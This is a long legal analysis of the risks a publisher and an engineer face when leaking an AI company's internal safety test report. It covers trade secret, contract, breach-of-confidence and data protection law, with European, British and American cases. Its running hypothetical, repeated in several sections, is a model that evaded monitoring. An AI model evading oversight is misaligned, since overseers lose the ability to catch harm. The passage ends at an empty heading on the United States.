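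The court ruled on 6 October, in an urgent procedure that allows a judge to act before a full trial. *Reflets.info*, a statement by the journalists' union SNJ-CGT, which supported the site, summarises the reasoning. The judge accepted that Reflets had not carried out the hack. He or she also found that the published information might concern Drahi's private life but was certainly not a trade secret, so the articles stayed online. However, the judge found that new articles based on the data threatened Altice with "imminent damage", and ordered Reflets not to publish any. Reflets also had to pay 4,500 euros in costs.

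This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Article 5. The judge examined several articles drawn from the files and found no trade secret in them, but still banned future articles. Whether a future article would reveal a secret, and whether an exception would protect it, depends on what it contains. The court avoided both questions by treating the threat of damage as enough. The lawyer Benoît Javaux called the decision an ambiguous message (Neuer, 2022, *Altice vs reflets.info*).

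The ban was also wide and vague. In a statement that a forum user reposted as *La première procédure bâillon au nom du secret des affaires* (hellomonde, 2022), Reflets said that it could no longer publish anything from the Hive files that it had not already covered, and that it did not know what penalty it would face if it did. The costs award was modest, but Reflets said the case was expensive for a small publisher and raised money from readers.

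Reflets appealed, with the support of another journalists' union. About a hundred media outlets warned that the order could end investigative reporting on business (Ernault, 2022, *Drahi ouvre un nouveau front dans la guerre des magnats contre l'information*). The court of appeal in Versailles heard the case on 23 November 2022. The October order was a quick decision by a lower court and is not the final word on the dispute or on French law, but it shows what a company can obtain within about two weeks of suing.

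Before the directive, companies had won cases against publishers in France under other confidentiality rules. In one, a financial news site revealed that a group of companies was in confidential talks to restructure its debts. According to the legal scholar Macorig Venier, the Cour de cassation sided with the companies in 2015 in a dispute over removing the articles, and a 2017 appeal ruling dealt with the damage they had suffered. That site's readers were mostly interested in corporate debt, whereas a publisher of AI safety news could claim a much wider public interest.

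### Version C in Europe

In version C, a hacker posts the engineer's report online and the reporter finds it there, as Reflets found the Hive files. If the company sues in France or Germany over publication of the finding that the model evaded monitoring, the publisher should win at a full trial. A court might well accept that the finding is a trade secret, because the directive counts likely harm to the company's business as a sign of commercial value. But exception (a) protects accurate reporting on a safety fault in a widely used product, and the reporter took no part in the hack.

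The technical passage is riskier to publish. It might have lost its secrecy if many people in the industry had already downloaded the file. If not, the publisher would need to explain why readers had to see the passage itself, since an accurate summary would usually serve them just as well.

The greater danger to a publisher comes before trial. *Reflets* suggests that a judge can still ban further articles based on a file, at least temporarily, after it has been posted online. Imminent damage could also justify banning a first article if the company learned of it in time. Fair reporting requires asking the company for comment, but this may give it time to seek a ban. The publisher can reduce the harm from a ban by putting the most important finding in the first article of a series.

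The publisher would have good arguments against such an order. Remedies under the directive must be proportionate and take account of the public interest, so a ban on everything in a file, regardless of its contents, is difficult to justify. The company must also be able to show the court evidence that a trade secret exists, and it may have to compensate the publisher if the ban turns out to be wrong. In France, a company that brings an abusive trade secret case can face a civil fine of up to 20 per cent of the damages it claimed, or up to 60,000 euros if it claimed none. These protections are less useful to a small site that cannot afford to wait for a trial.

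The same exceptions apply in versions A and B, but the company can also sue the engineer, whose purpose and good faith then become relevant. In the UK, the outcome in all three versions depends on the judge-made defence.

### How often defendants use the exceptions

The directive required the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) to report on trade secret litigation. EUIPO's *Trade Secrets Litigation Trends in the EU* (2023) analysed about 700 judgments from January 2017 to October 2022. Most disputes were between employers and current or former employees, and the disputes concerned commercial information more often than technical information. The study's summary gives no figure for how often defendants relied on the exceptions in Article 5. The study's legal analysis has chapters on the definition of a trade secret, unlawful acts, court measures and proportionality, but none on the exceptions.

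Trade secret cases against the press are therefore probably rare, but that does not show that the law seldom affects journalists, because the study counted only published judgments. It could not include a newspaper that dropped a story after a lawyer's letter, or an engineer who decided not to call a reporter. EUIPO also noted that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet had an opportunity to clarify key provisions of the directive, so national judges have had to interpret them without much guidance.

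EUIPO found in its study that when companies use confidentiality agreements to protect information, it is crucial that the agreements clearly identify what they cover. This finding would help the engineer, because a frontier AI company that made staff promise to keep everything secret could have more trouble proving that it took reasonable steps to protect the report.

The European Commission was supposed to fill some of these gaps. The directive's last chapter, *Sanctions, reporting and final provisions*, required it to examine the effects on freedom of expression in a report due in June 2022, and to evaluate the whole directive by 9 June 2026. Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, published on 14 August 2026, still described the evaluation as forthcoming, and it does not appear to have come out since. A separate Commission study has recommended explanatory guidelines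 and possible amendments to the directive, according to CMS's *European Commission publishes report on the legal protection of trade secrets*. That study is about companies that hesitate to share data with each other, and guidelines written for them may do little to clarify when a journalist can publish a leaked document.

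## Confidentiality agreements and breach of confidence

Breach of contract is the easiest claim for a company to bring against a source, and an American source has few defences to it. Under English law, a company can also sue people for breach of confidence, even if they never promised to keep the information secret. However, English judges have developed a public interest defence to breach of confidence that suits AI safety leaks unusually well, and publishers depend on that defence under the UK's trade secret regulations.

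### What employees sign

A confidentiality clause forbids an employee from disclosing the company's non-public information. Employees usually sign one when they join, and it still binds them after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, which can include true statements and opinions based on public facts. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearings are normally closed, and a judge can overturn the result only on narrow grounds.

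Companies often put non-disparagement and arbitration clauses in severance agreements, which departing employees sign in return for money. If the hypothetical engineer had signed both of these and a confidentiality clause, handing the test report to a reporter would break the confidentiality clause. Telling the reporter that the release was reckless would break the non-disparagement clause, even if the engineer revealed nothing secret. An arbitrator would decide what the engineer owed.

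### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which put at risk nearly two million dollars of vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. OpenAI told departing staff in exit letters that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

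The agreements, which Kelsey Piper reported on in Vox on 17 May 2024, forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreements existed. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said that the provision allowing it to do so should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where those obligations were mutual.

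No court was involved, so the episode did not settle whether the agreements were enforceable. A lawyer could have argued that they were invalid because OpenAI extracted them by threatening to take away something employees already owned, but few people would risk most of their savings to test that argument. The reversal covered only criticism, so former staff could now say that OpenAI was careless about safety but still could not hand over an internal document to prove it.

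In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and asked companies not to retaliate against employees who make risk-related confidential information public after other channels have failed. A company that accepted this request would be giving employees a contractual right close to a public interest defence, and an engineer who had first reported the fault internally could rely on it.

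The following month The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

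### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta enforced a severance agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who was a director of global public policy at the company, then called Facebook, until it dismissed her in 2017. The agreement forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff or its products. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses executives of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government. Four days before publication, Meta began an arbitration against her and her publishers, Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron.

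The emergency arbitrator ruled on 12 March, a day after the book came out in the United States. Wynn-Williams had not taken part in the hearing, and she alleges that Meta sent notice only to an old email address it knew she did not use. The arbitrator decided he had no power over the publishers, because they had not signed the severance agreement, so the book stayed on sale. But he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it, to make no critical comments about Meta "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false", and to retract earlier ones where she could. At the end of March he refused to lift the order and suggested that it also barred informal discussions with legislators. She nevertheless testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April.

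*Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026) gives her account of how the dispute widened in 2026. Meta's representatives attended her public appearances, and in March the company asked the arbitrator now handling the case to fine her $1,500 for each alleged breach of the order. It was already claiming $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement. In April the arbitrator said she would probably violate the order by appearing at an event if she knew, or should have known, that her presence would encourage sales. The following month, she sat on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales without speaking. Meta asked for further sanctions anyway, partly because the other panellists had criticised the company.

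In June she sued Meta in federal court in California. She argues that the order is an unconstitutional prior restraint and that she signed the agreement under duress, because she needed health insurance after pregnancy complications and Meta owed her more than $300,000 in expenses. *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta told the Associated Press she was using the legal process to sell books, and called the memoir "divorced from reality". At a hearing in August, the company argued that she had agreed to arbitrate when she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. In early December, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) still described her as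 subject to the order.

Her First Amendment argument is stronger than it would be against a purely private order, because Meta needs a court to enforce an arbitrator's award against someone who refuses to comply. Meta's best answer is that people can agree to give up some of their freedom to speak, and that she did so for a large sum. The court could also decide the case without reaching the constitutional question. A federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment reject arbitration clauses they signed before the dispute, and she says it covers the dispute about her book. An engineer whose complaint was about an AI model could not use that law.

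Meta failed to stop Wynn-Williams's book but has restricted her for more than a year and a half, without any finding that what she wrote was false. The restrictions may be harder to enforce outside the United States. She lives in London, and an English court can refuse to enforce a foreign award that conflicts with public policy, though English judges seldom do so.

### When courts refuse to enforce the promise

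American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. They are most willing to do so when an employee reports illegal conduct to the authorities, and they consider how much material the employee took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud on the government had copied tens of thousands of pages of her employer's files. The federal appeal court that covers California saw some merit in a public policy exception, but held that it would not excuse such indiscriminate copying. The small amount taken helps an engineer who gives a single report to a newspaper, but the choice of recipient hurts the engineer's case because a newspaper has no official power to investigate.

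SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. The OpenAI complaint alleged a very similar practice. Wynn-Williams makes the same objection to a clause in her own agreement that bars her from recovering money from claims a government agency brings on her behalf.

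The rule helps the engineer only if the company misled investors, and even then it protects talking to the SEC, not to a reporter. A company can comply with the rule by adding a sentence to its agreement that permits reports to government agencies, while still forbidding every leak to the press.

California's law goes further because it protects some public speech. The Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, bars employers from putting terms in separation agreements that prohibit "the disclosure of information about unlawful acts in the workplace", and it makes such terms unenforceable. The employee can therefore speak to a newspaper about such acts. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), a case about Google's confidentiality rules, a California appeal court said that several of the state's labour laws together establish an "employee anti gag rule".

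These laws have gaps that matter for AI safety. The 2022 Act covers conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful, so it would not help an engineer whose employer lawfully released a faulty model. It also lets companies protect trade secrets and other confidential information unrelated to unlawful acts in the workplace. Wynn-Williams faces a different difficulty because she signed her agreement more than four years before the Act took effect. She also relies on federal labour law, under which an administrative judge ruled against similar terms in other Meta severance agreements in 2024. That law does not protect supervisors, so she stresses that she could not hire or dismiss anyone on her own authority. It protects employees who discuss their working conditions, which would hardly include a model's tendency to evade monitoring.

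In the United Kingdom, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void to the extent that it "purports to preclude the worker from making a protected disclosure". The section covers severance agreements as well as employment contracts, and it applies to disclosures to the press that meet the statute's strict conditions. The rest of the agreement remains binding, so an engineer who misjudges those conditions has breached a valid obligation and may not find out until a tribunal rules.

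### Suing the publisher over the source's promise

A reporter who has signed nothing cannot breach the engineer's contract, but can be liable for persuading the engineer to breach it. In England, the company must show that the reporter knew of the obligation, or deliberately avoided finding out, and intentionally caused the breach. American states recognise a similar claim, usually called tortious interference with contract. Courts in both countries can accept a justification, and exposing a danger to the public is a plausible one.

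In 1995 CBS withheld an interview with Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, because its lawyers feared that the company would sue the network for inducing him to break his confidentiality agreement. Wigand had told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that Brown & Williamson knew nicotine was addictive and had manipulated its effect. CBS broadcast a version of the story without the interview, then showed the interview in full in February 1996, after The Wall Street Journal had published his testimony from a court case. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand but not CBS, and it dropped the suit in 1997 as part of a settlement between tobacco companies and the states.

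CBS had reason to worry because it had paid Wigand as a consultant and agreed to cover his legal costs if the company sued him. Ordinary reporting is safer. In *Seminole Tribe of Florida v. Times Publishing* (2001), a Florida appeal court rejected a claim that newspaper reporters had wrongfully interfered with a tribe's relations with its employees by asking them for confidential information. The court regarded such requests as routine newsgathering. As in trade secret law, the risk rises if the reporter asks for a particular file. It also rises if the reporter pays for the file or promises to protect the engineer from the consequences, though the engineer may be unable to speak without a promise to pay legal costs.

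### Breach of confidence in England

English courts protect some confidential information even without a contract. In *Coco v. A.N. Clark* (1969), Mr Justice Megarry said that the information must have the necessary quality of confidence, that the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imposed a duty of confidence, and that they must have used it without authority to the owner's detriment. Later cases relaxed the second requirement. In the *Spycatcher* litigation over a former MI5 officer's memoir, Lord Goff gave the example of an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street. A passer-by who picks it up owes a duty of confidence because they can see what it is. A reporter who opens an envelope and finds an AI company's internal test report owes a duty for the same reason.

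The public interest defence began as a narrow rule about wrongdoing. In *Gartside v. Outram* (1856), a judge held that nobody could be bound to keep an iniquity secret. *Initial Services v. Putterill* (1967) extended the rule to leaks to the press. When Putterill resigned as sales manager of a laundry company, he took documents and gave information to the Daily Mail, which reported that laundries had agreed to keep prices up and that his employer had misled customers about the reason for a price increase. The company sued him and asked the Court of Appeal to strike out his defence before trial.

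The court refused. Lord Denning said that the exception covered any misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest, not only crime and fraud, but that the disclosure must be to someone with a proper interest in receiving it. Here the obvious recipient was the official who kept the register of price agreements, but Lord Denning thought that some misdeeds might justify telling the press. He left open what would happen if an employee acted out of spite or sold the information. Two years later, in *Fraser v. Evans*, he described iniquity as merely one example of a just cause for breaking confidence.

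### The breath-testing memos

*Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984) concerned the Intoximeter 3000, a Lion product and one of two machines that the Home Secretary had approved for measuring alcohol on drivers' breath. The police had begun using the results as evidence in 1983, and a driver could be convicted on the machine's reading. Two technicians, Evans and Smith, left the company with copies of internal memos that cast doubt on the machine's accuracy, and offered them to the press. The Daily Express wanted to publish their contents.

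Lion sued the two technicians and the newspaper for breach of confidence and infringement of copyright, and a judge banned them from using the documents until trial. Nobody disputed that the memos were confidential or that the technicians had broken their duty by taking them. Lion had not acted illegally or dishonestly, so it argued that the defendants had no iniquity to expose and therefore no defence.

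The Court of Appeal lifted the ban. Lord Justice Griffiths saw no sensible reason to limit the defence to cases of wrongdoing by the company. Lord Justice Stephenson said that the public may be entitled to receive some confidential information, and the press may have a duty to publish it, even if the source obtained it unlawfully and whatever the source's motive. The memos raised a serious question about the life and liberty of an unknown number of people, because an inaccurate machine could lead to innocent drivers being convicted.

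The judges also set limits on the defence. Stephenson distinguished what interests the public from what it is in the public interest to reveal, and pointed out that newspapers have a commercial reason to confuse the two. He accepted that a source may sometimes serve the public better by going to the police or another responsible body than to the press. Griffiths did not want to create a "mole's charter". He expected that when a company had done nothing wrong, a court would refuse a temporary ban only in exceptional cases, and he thought this was one of them.

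The court ruled before trial, so it decided only that the defendants had a serious defence that might succeed. They did not have to prove that the machine was faulty, and a government survey published the following year was broadly reassuring about the machines. The case therefore protects a source who raises a well-founded doubt, even if later tests resolve it in the company's favour, which could realistically happen with a disputed AI safety test.

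### From just cause to proportionality

The Human Rights Act 1998 brought Article 10 into British law and changed how judges explain the defence. The leading case is *Associated Newspapers v. Prince of Wales* (2006). The Mail on Sunday had printed extracts from a journal in which Prince Charles described the handover of Hong Kong to China and mocked Chinese officials. A member of his office had leaked it in breach of her contract. The newspaper argued that the public was entitled to know the political views of the heir to the throne.

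The Court of Appeal ruled for the prince. It held that a court must ask whether, in all the circumstances, it is in the public interest to breach the duty of confidence, not just whether the information is of public interest. The court must also ask whether restricting publication is a proportionate way to protect that duty. The public has an interest in people keeping their promises, so confidentiality carries some weight even when the secret is trivial.

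This approach gives judges more discretion than *Lion* did. A publisher can win without showing wrongdoing or even danger if publication does little harm, but it can lose despite having a good story if its source was in a position of trust or it printed more than it needed to. A signed agreement can strengthen the case for secrecy. In *ABC v. Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped The Daily Telegraph from reporting allegations of misconduct against a businessman. Five people had accepted payments and signed non-disclosure agreements, and the court stressed that they had independent legal advice. Two days later Lord Hain used parliamentary privilege to name the businessman as Sir Philip Green, who then dropped the case.

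An English court confirmed in 2021 that a defendant can rely on the public interest defence even if they obtained the information unlawfully. This follows from *Lion*, where the technicians had taken the memos without permission. Courts still weigh the illegality, but it does not automatically defeat the defence.

A court can restrain part of a story and allow the rest, as in *Attorney General v. BBC* (2022). The BBC wanted to report that a man known as X, an agent of the security service MI5, was a dangerous extremist who had used his position to terrorise a former partner. The Attorney General sought an injunction for breach of confidence, arguing that naming him would endanger his life. *HMAG v BBC* (Chamberlain, 2022), a preliminary ruling on whether to hold the hearing in public, records that the government accepted the BBC could criticise MI5's use of agents without identifying anyone.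 The judge could see no legal basis for stopping a story about X that left out his name. In April 2022 he barred the BBC from identifying X but allowed it to broadcast the rest, which it did.

In the earlier ruling, Chamberlain also recorded the BBC's complaints that the government had not specified which information was confidential, as English court rules require, and that it wanted an order barring the BBC from broadcasting any of the material without the government's written agreement. The publisher of an AI leak could raise both objections if a company claimed that an entire test report was confidential.

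The judge heard part of the evidence without the BBC or its lawyers present. In 2025 MI5 apologised after the BBC showed that MI5 had given the court false evidence about their earlier dealings. AI companies cannot use that secret procedure in an ordinary lawsuit, but they could ask a judge to keep technical evidence confidential. A publisher would struggle to challenge a claim of harm that it could not discuss with outside experts.

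### The engineer's report in an English court

If the engineer works in London, the company can easily establish a breach of confidence, so everything would depend on the public interest defence.

*Lion* helps the engineer a great deal. In both cases, technical staff leaked genuine internal documents that raised doubts about a product people already relied on, so delay could cause harm. The maker had broken no law in either case. The company would stress that a reading from Lion's machine could lead directly to a driver's conviction, while a model that evades monitoring may never hurt anyone. It might also say that its staff had weighed the result and that outsiders will misread it. The engineer would answer that monitoring exists to catch harm before it happens, and that users cannot protect themselves against a weakness they have not heard of.

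A court would probably let a publisher report what the tests showed, but restrict it from naming staff, quoting users' conversations or printing the technical passage, as *Attorney General v. BBC* suggests. Under section 12 of the Human Rights Act, a judge can ban publication before trial only if the company is likely to succeed at trial, and must have particular regard to the importance of free expression. That test is harder for companies to meet than the one Lion faced in 1984.

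The company's most persuasive argument would be that the engineer should have gone to a regulator first. It could cite *Francome v. Mirror Group* (1984), in which the Court of Appeal stopped the Daily Mirror from using illegal recordings of a jockey's phone calls. The judges thought that if the tapes showed wrongdoing, the police or the Jockey Club, which then regulated racing, could deal with it without the newspaper publishing them. The company would say that the UK's AI Security Institute has the expertise to judge the fault and could do so without exposing trade secrets to rivals.

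The engineer could reply that there must be a regulator able to act. The government set up the institute without power to order a model off the market, and the institute began by testing models with the companies' cooperation. In *Lion*, the court did not require the technicians to go first to the Home Office, the natural authority, which had approved the machine and had a stake in defending it. An institute that had tested the model before release and missed the problem would be in a similar position, though it would gain little from protecting the company.

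As under the Strasbourg criteria, earlier warnings would help the engineer, especially if the institute had received one and nothing changed. An engineer who went to a newspaper on the day of the test would have a weak case, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The publisher has an argument that the engineer lacks, because a confidential report to an official would not inform the model's users. That argument was difficult to make about a jockey's phone calls but easy to make for drivers who could lose their licences.

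In version B, the borrowed login would count against the engineer, but the defence would remain available. The login would count less against a reporter who had no part in its use. In version C, the hacker's post weakens the company's breach of confidence claim, much as it weakens a trade secret claim, because a duty of confidence generally ends when the information becomes public.

A successful public interest defence defeats a claim for damages or an injunction over the disclosure, but it does not by itself make the engineer's dismissal unlawful. The defence may be unavailable in practice if the engineer signed an American contract with an arbitration clause, because an arbitrator in California would apply the law that the contract specifies.

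## Data protection law and the journalism exemption

Data protection law gives rights to the people whose information is in a leaked file, and it lets a regulator investigate and fine anyone who mishandles that information. Trade secret and confidentiality claims, by contrast, belong to the company. The EU's law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. The UK's journalism exemption is broad, while publishers in the EU depend on their own country's exemption.

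### Personal data in a test report

Personal data does not have to be private. The notes accompanying the ICO's *Data protection and journalism code of practice* (2023) explain that even a job title or an opinion about someone counts. The engineer's report therefore contains personal data wherever it names a tester or quotes a manager's message. The users' conversations contain far more, because people tell chatbots about their health, politics and sex lives. Information of this kind is special category data, which the law protects more strictly. Using data includes collecting and storing it, so a publisher's duties begin when the reporter saves the file.

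Without an exemption, the publisher would first need a lawful basis for using the data. It could hardly ask everyone in the file for consent, so it would have to show that its legitimate interests outweighed theirs. Special category data require a further condition. One such condition covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves, but it would not help in version C, where a hacker rather than the users published the conversations.

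The publisher would also have to tell the people in the file that it had their data, within a month or by publication if that came sooner. Under the GDPR, this notice must say where the data came from. Anyone can also make an access request, which entitles them to a copy of their data and to whatever the publisher knows about its source. The company cannot make one, because the right belongs to individuals, but a manager named in the report can. Both duties threaten the engineer more than the publisher, because they could identify the engineer as the source.

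Staff and users could also ask the publisher to erase their data. The ICO explains that the right to erasure does not apply where a publisher needs the data to exercise freedom of expression, and that a publisher can withhold a privacy notice if giving it would seriously impair the journalism. But publishers would have to argue these points one request at a time.

### Article 85 and its national versions

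Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to exempt journalism from much of the regulation where this is necessary. The 1995 directive that came before the GDPR had a similar provision, Verfassungsblog notes. A comparison by a European Commission expert group found that governments had used the article in various ways, and the differences are large:

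- Sweden does not apply the GDPR where it would conflict with the country's constitutional laws on press freedom. It also exempts journalism from most of the regulation's duties.
- Italy lets journalists use personal data without consent, but only as far as the information is essential to reporting on a matter of public interest. The data protection authority can fine those who go further.
- Romania's 2018 law exempts journalism only if the person has manifestly made the data public, or if the data are closely connected with their public role or with the public character of the events they were involved in.
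- Hungary had no general exemption for the press when its courts and regulator dealt with Forbes in 2020.

A Swedish newspaper could therefore print the engineer's report with little concern for the GDPR. A Romanian one could argue that the staff took part in events of a public character, but would find it very hard to justify publishing the users' conversations. According to the GDPR's preamble, the law of the country to which the publisher is subject applies, so the newsroom's location matters more than the AI company's.

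An exemption can also be too broad. In December 2022, Austria's Constitutional Court struck down an almost complete exemption for media companies because it always put journalism ahead of data protection. A narrower version took effect in July 2024.

The EU Court of Justice's rulings on the exemption have mostly concerned what counts as journalism. *Satamedia* (2008) involved a Finnish company that printed the incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper, using public tax records, and a related company that sent the figures to customers by text message. The court said that journalism should be interpreted broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public by any medium, but that exemptions must go no further than strictly necessary. The Finnish courts then decided that publishing the records in bulk was not journalism, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted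 that decision in 2017. A site that posted thousands of leaked chatbot conversations unedited would face the same objection.

*Buivids* (2019) is more helpful to sources. A Latvian man filmed police officers while he gave a statement at a police station and posted the video on YouTube. The Court of Justice held that this could count as journalism even though he was not a journalist, and that he did not have to prove that the police had broken the law. An engineer who published the safety finding on a personal blog could make the same argument and would not need to show that the release was unlawful.

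### Conditions of the British exemption

The UK exemption is in Schedule 2 to the Data Protection Act 2018. A newsroom that prepares properly can meet each of its four conditions fairly easily.

The publisher must use the data for journalism, although it can also use it for other purposes. The ICO gives the example of a campaign group, so an AI safety charity that published leaked information could qualify. The publisher must also act with a view to publication. This condition covers everything a reporter gathers for a story, including material that is never published, and the Court of Appeal held in *Campbell v. MGN* (2002) that the exemption continues after publication.

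The publisher must believe that publication is in the public interest, and the belief must be objectively reasonable. A publisher can be wrong about the public interest and still keep the exemption, because the regulator and the courts do not replace the editor's judgement with their own. The ICO's examples of the public interest include protecting public safety, preventing people from being misled, and exposing incompetence or unethical behaviour, none of which requires an illegal act. The publisher must also take account of industry codes such as the Editors' Code of Practice, which most national newspapers follow.

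Finally, the publisher has to judge separately for each duty whether complying would be incompatible with the journalism. Warning staff before publication would endanger the story, but the reporter could correct a misspelt name without harming it. The exemption never removes the duty to keep the file secure, so a newsroom that left the users' conversations on an unprotected drive would be liable however good its story was.

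A court must normally pause a data protection claim while a publisher holds unpublished material solely for journalism, and the regulator needs a court's permission to fine a publisher over journalism. The ICO also says in *Complaints, enforcement, and investigations* that it will reserve its strongest measures for the most serious incidents. A manager named in the report therefore can't easily use data protection law to stop the first article, though the company can still ask for an injunction for breach of confidence.

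### The section 170 offence

The section 170 offence, set out in *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018), covers taking or disclosing personal data without the company's consent. It also covers procuring such a disclosure to someone else, so a reporter who asks the engineer for the file could commit it. Selling data obtained this way is a separate offence.

There are several defences, which the accused has to prove. One applies if the accused believed they had a legal right to act, and another if they believed the company would have consented had it known the circumstances. Neither suits a leak that the company would obviously have forbidden. A third covers disclosures necessary to prevent or detect crime, so it does not help when the release was lawful.

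That leaves the general public interest defence and the easier one for journalism, which requires only a reasonable belief that the act was justified in the public interest. The journalism defence refers to publication "by a person", not by the accused, so an engineer who gives the report to a newspaper can rely on it too. A prosecutor might reply that the engineer's purpose was to expose the company, not to practise journalism, but that distinction is hard to defend after *Buivids*. It would be much easier to defend if the engineer had gathered files for months before thinking of the press.

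### Demands on the press

Regulators and wealthy individuals have used the GDPR against journalists since its first year. In November 2018 the Romanian investigative outlet RISE Project described a suitcase of documents that appeared to link a construction company suspected of fraud to Liviu Dragnea, the leader of the governing party. Three days later the data protection authority ordered RISE to reveal its sources (OCCRP, *Romania Orders Journalists Investigating Corruption to Give Up Sources*, 2018). RISE faced a fine of up to 20 million euros. The authority's letter objected to documents, photographs and video that RISE had posted on Facebook (OCCRP, *English Translation of the Letter from the Romanian Data Protection Authority*, 2018).

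Analysts told the Committee to Protect Journalists that the authority was abusing the law (CPJ, *EU data protection law used to try to muzzle Rise Project*, 2019), and a European Commission spokesman warned Romania (IAPP, *Romanian government accused of using GDPR to stop investigation*). The case is an uncomfortable precedent for AI leaks because the authority demanded the source directly, without the hearing a court would normally hold before ordering this.

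In the Hungarian case, a court ordered Forbes Hungary in January 2020 to recall an issue containing its list of the richest Hungarians, because the family behind the energy drink maker Hell Energy objected to appearing in it. Later that year the data protection authority fined the publisher 4.5 million forints, or about 13,000 euros, largely for not telling the people on the list how it had weighed their interests against its own. Forbes had used public company records, not leaked material. If a list based on such records can lead to a recall, a publisher in a country without a proper exemption has good reason to worry about publishing leaked internal messages.

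Italy's privacy authority has been stricter about private communications. In October 2025 it fined the public broadcaster RAI 150,000 euros because its programme *Report* had aired a phone call between Gennaro Sangiuliano, a former minister, and his wife (LaPresse's *Sangiuliano case Privacy Authority sanctions Rai for Report programme* (2025)). A court in Rome overturned the fine three months later (LaPresse's *Sangiuliano case Rome court overturns Privacy Authority sanction against Report* (2026)). The programme's presenter said the court had found the broadcast to be in the public interest. But the Italian law firm Legance, in *Italian data protection has mandatory time limits for exercising its sanctioning powers*, emphasises the procedural point that the authority had to act within a fixed period.

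The authority's deadline also decided a dispute closer to an AI leak, over emails that two RAI programmes had shown in 2020. The authority banned RAI from showing them again, but the court treated the deadline as binding and the authority had missed it (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Siri case Report privacy guarantor sanction out of time*). These rulings protect Italian broadcasters when the regulator acts late, but they are weaker evidence that a fine imposed on time over leaked messages would fail.

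### British cases since 2024

In June 2026 a county court judge dismissed a claim by the television historian Laurence Westgaph against the publisher Mill Media. Its Liverpool title had interviewed more than a dozen sources about allegations against him, and he had used access requests to seek all the data it held on him and information about the sources. *Court sets precedent on source protection in Westgaph-Mill Media case* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the case was probably the first court test of the journalism exemption against such a request. The judge found that Westgaph clearly wanted the sources' identities. The publisher had breached the law only by answering one request 22 days late.

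The ruling is encouraging for the engineer, but a county court decision does not bind other judges. Mill Media also spent more than £75,000 and recovered none of it. A wealthy executive could impose the same cost on a small newsletter by bringing a bad claim.

Publishers lost a more important case the following month. The Daily Mail had printed photographs of Dale Vince, a businessman and Labour donor, directly under a headline about a "sex harassment" donor, who was someone else. The article made this clear further down, so Vince's libel claim failed, but he won under data protection law. In *Dale Vince v. Associated Newspapers Limited* (2026), the Court of Appeal held that the layout was unfair to him because it misled people who read only the headline. Neither side knew of an earlier claim of this kind that had succeeded in Britain or the rest of Europe.

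The judges also said the journalism exemption would not have protected the newspaper, because there was no evidence that anyone there had considered whether treating the data fairly was incompatible with the journalism. Nor, given the requirements of the Editors' Code, could the newspaper reasonably have believed that a misleading layout was in the public interest. A barrister at 5 Essex Chambers, in *Mail Order Justice* (2026), called the case a strong candidate for the Supreme Court and a potential route for people aggrieved by journalism. A story about the engineer's report could face the same problem if it put a photograph of a named researcher under a headline accusing the company of hiding a fault.

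A publisher's liability for small data protection errors depends partly on a case about pension statements. The administrator of a police pension scheme posted the statements of 432 current and former officers to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held in 2025 that claimants do not have to show a minimum level of harm. The administrator appealed, and the UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) was awaiting judgment in October. If the officers win, a publisher that wrongly exposed hundreds of chatbot users could face hundreds of modest claims.

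### The United States

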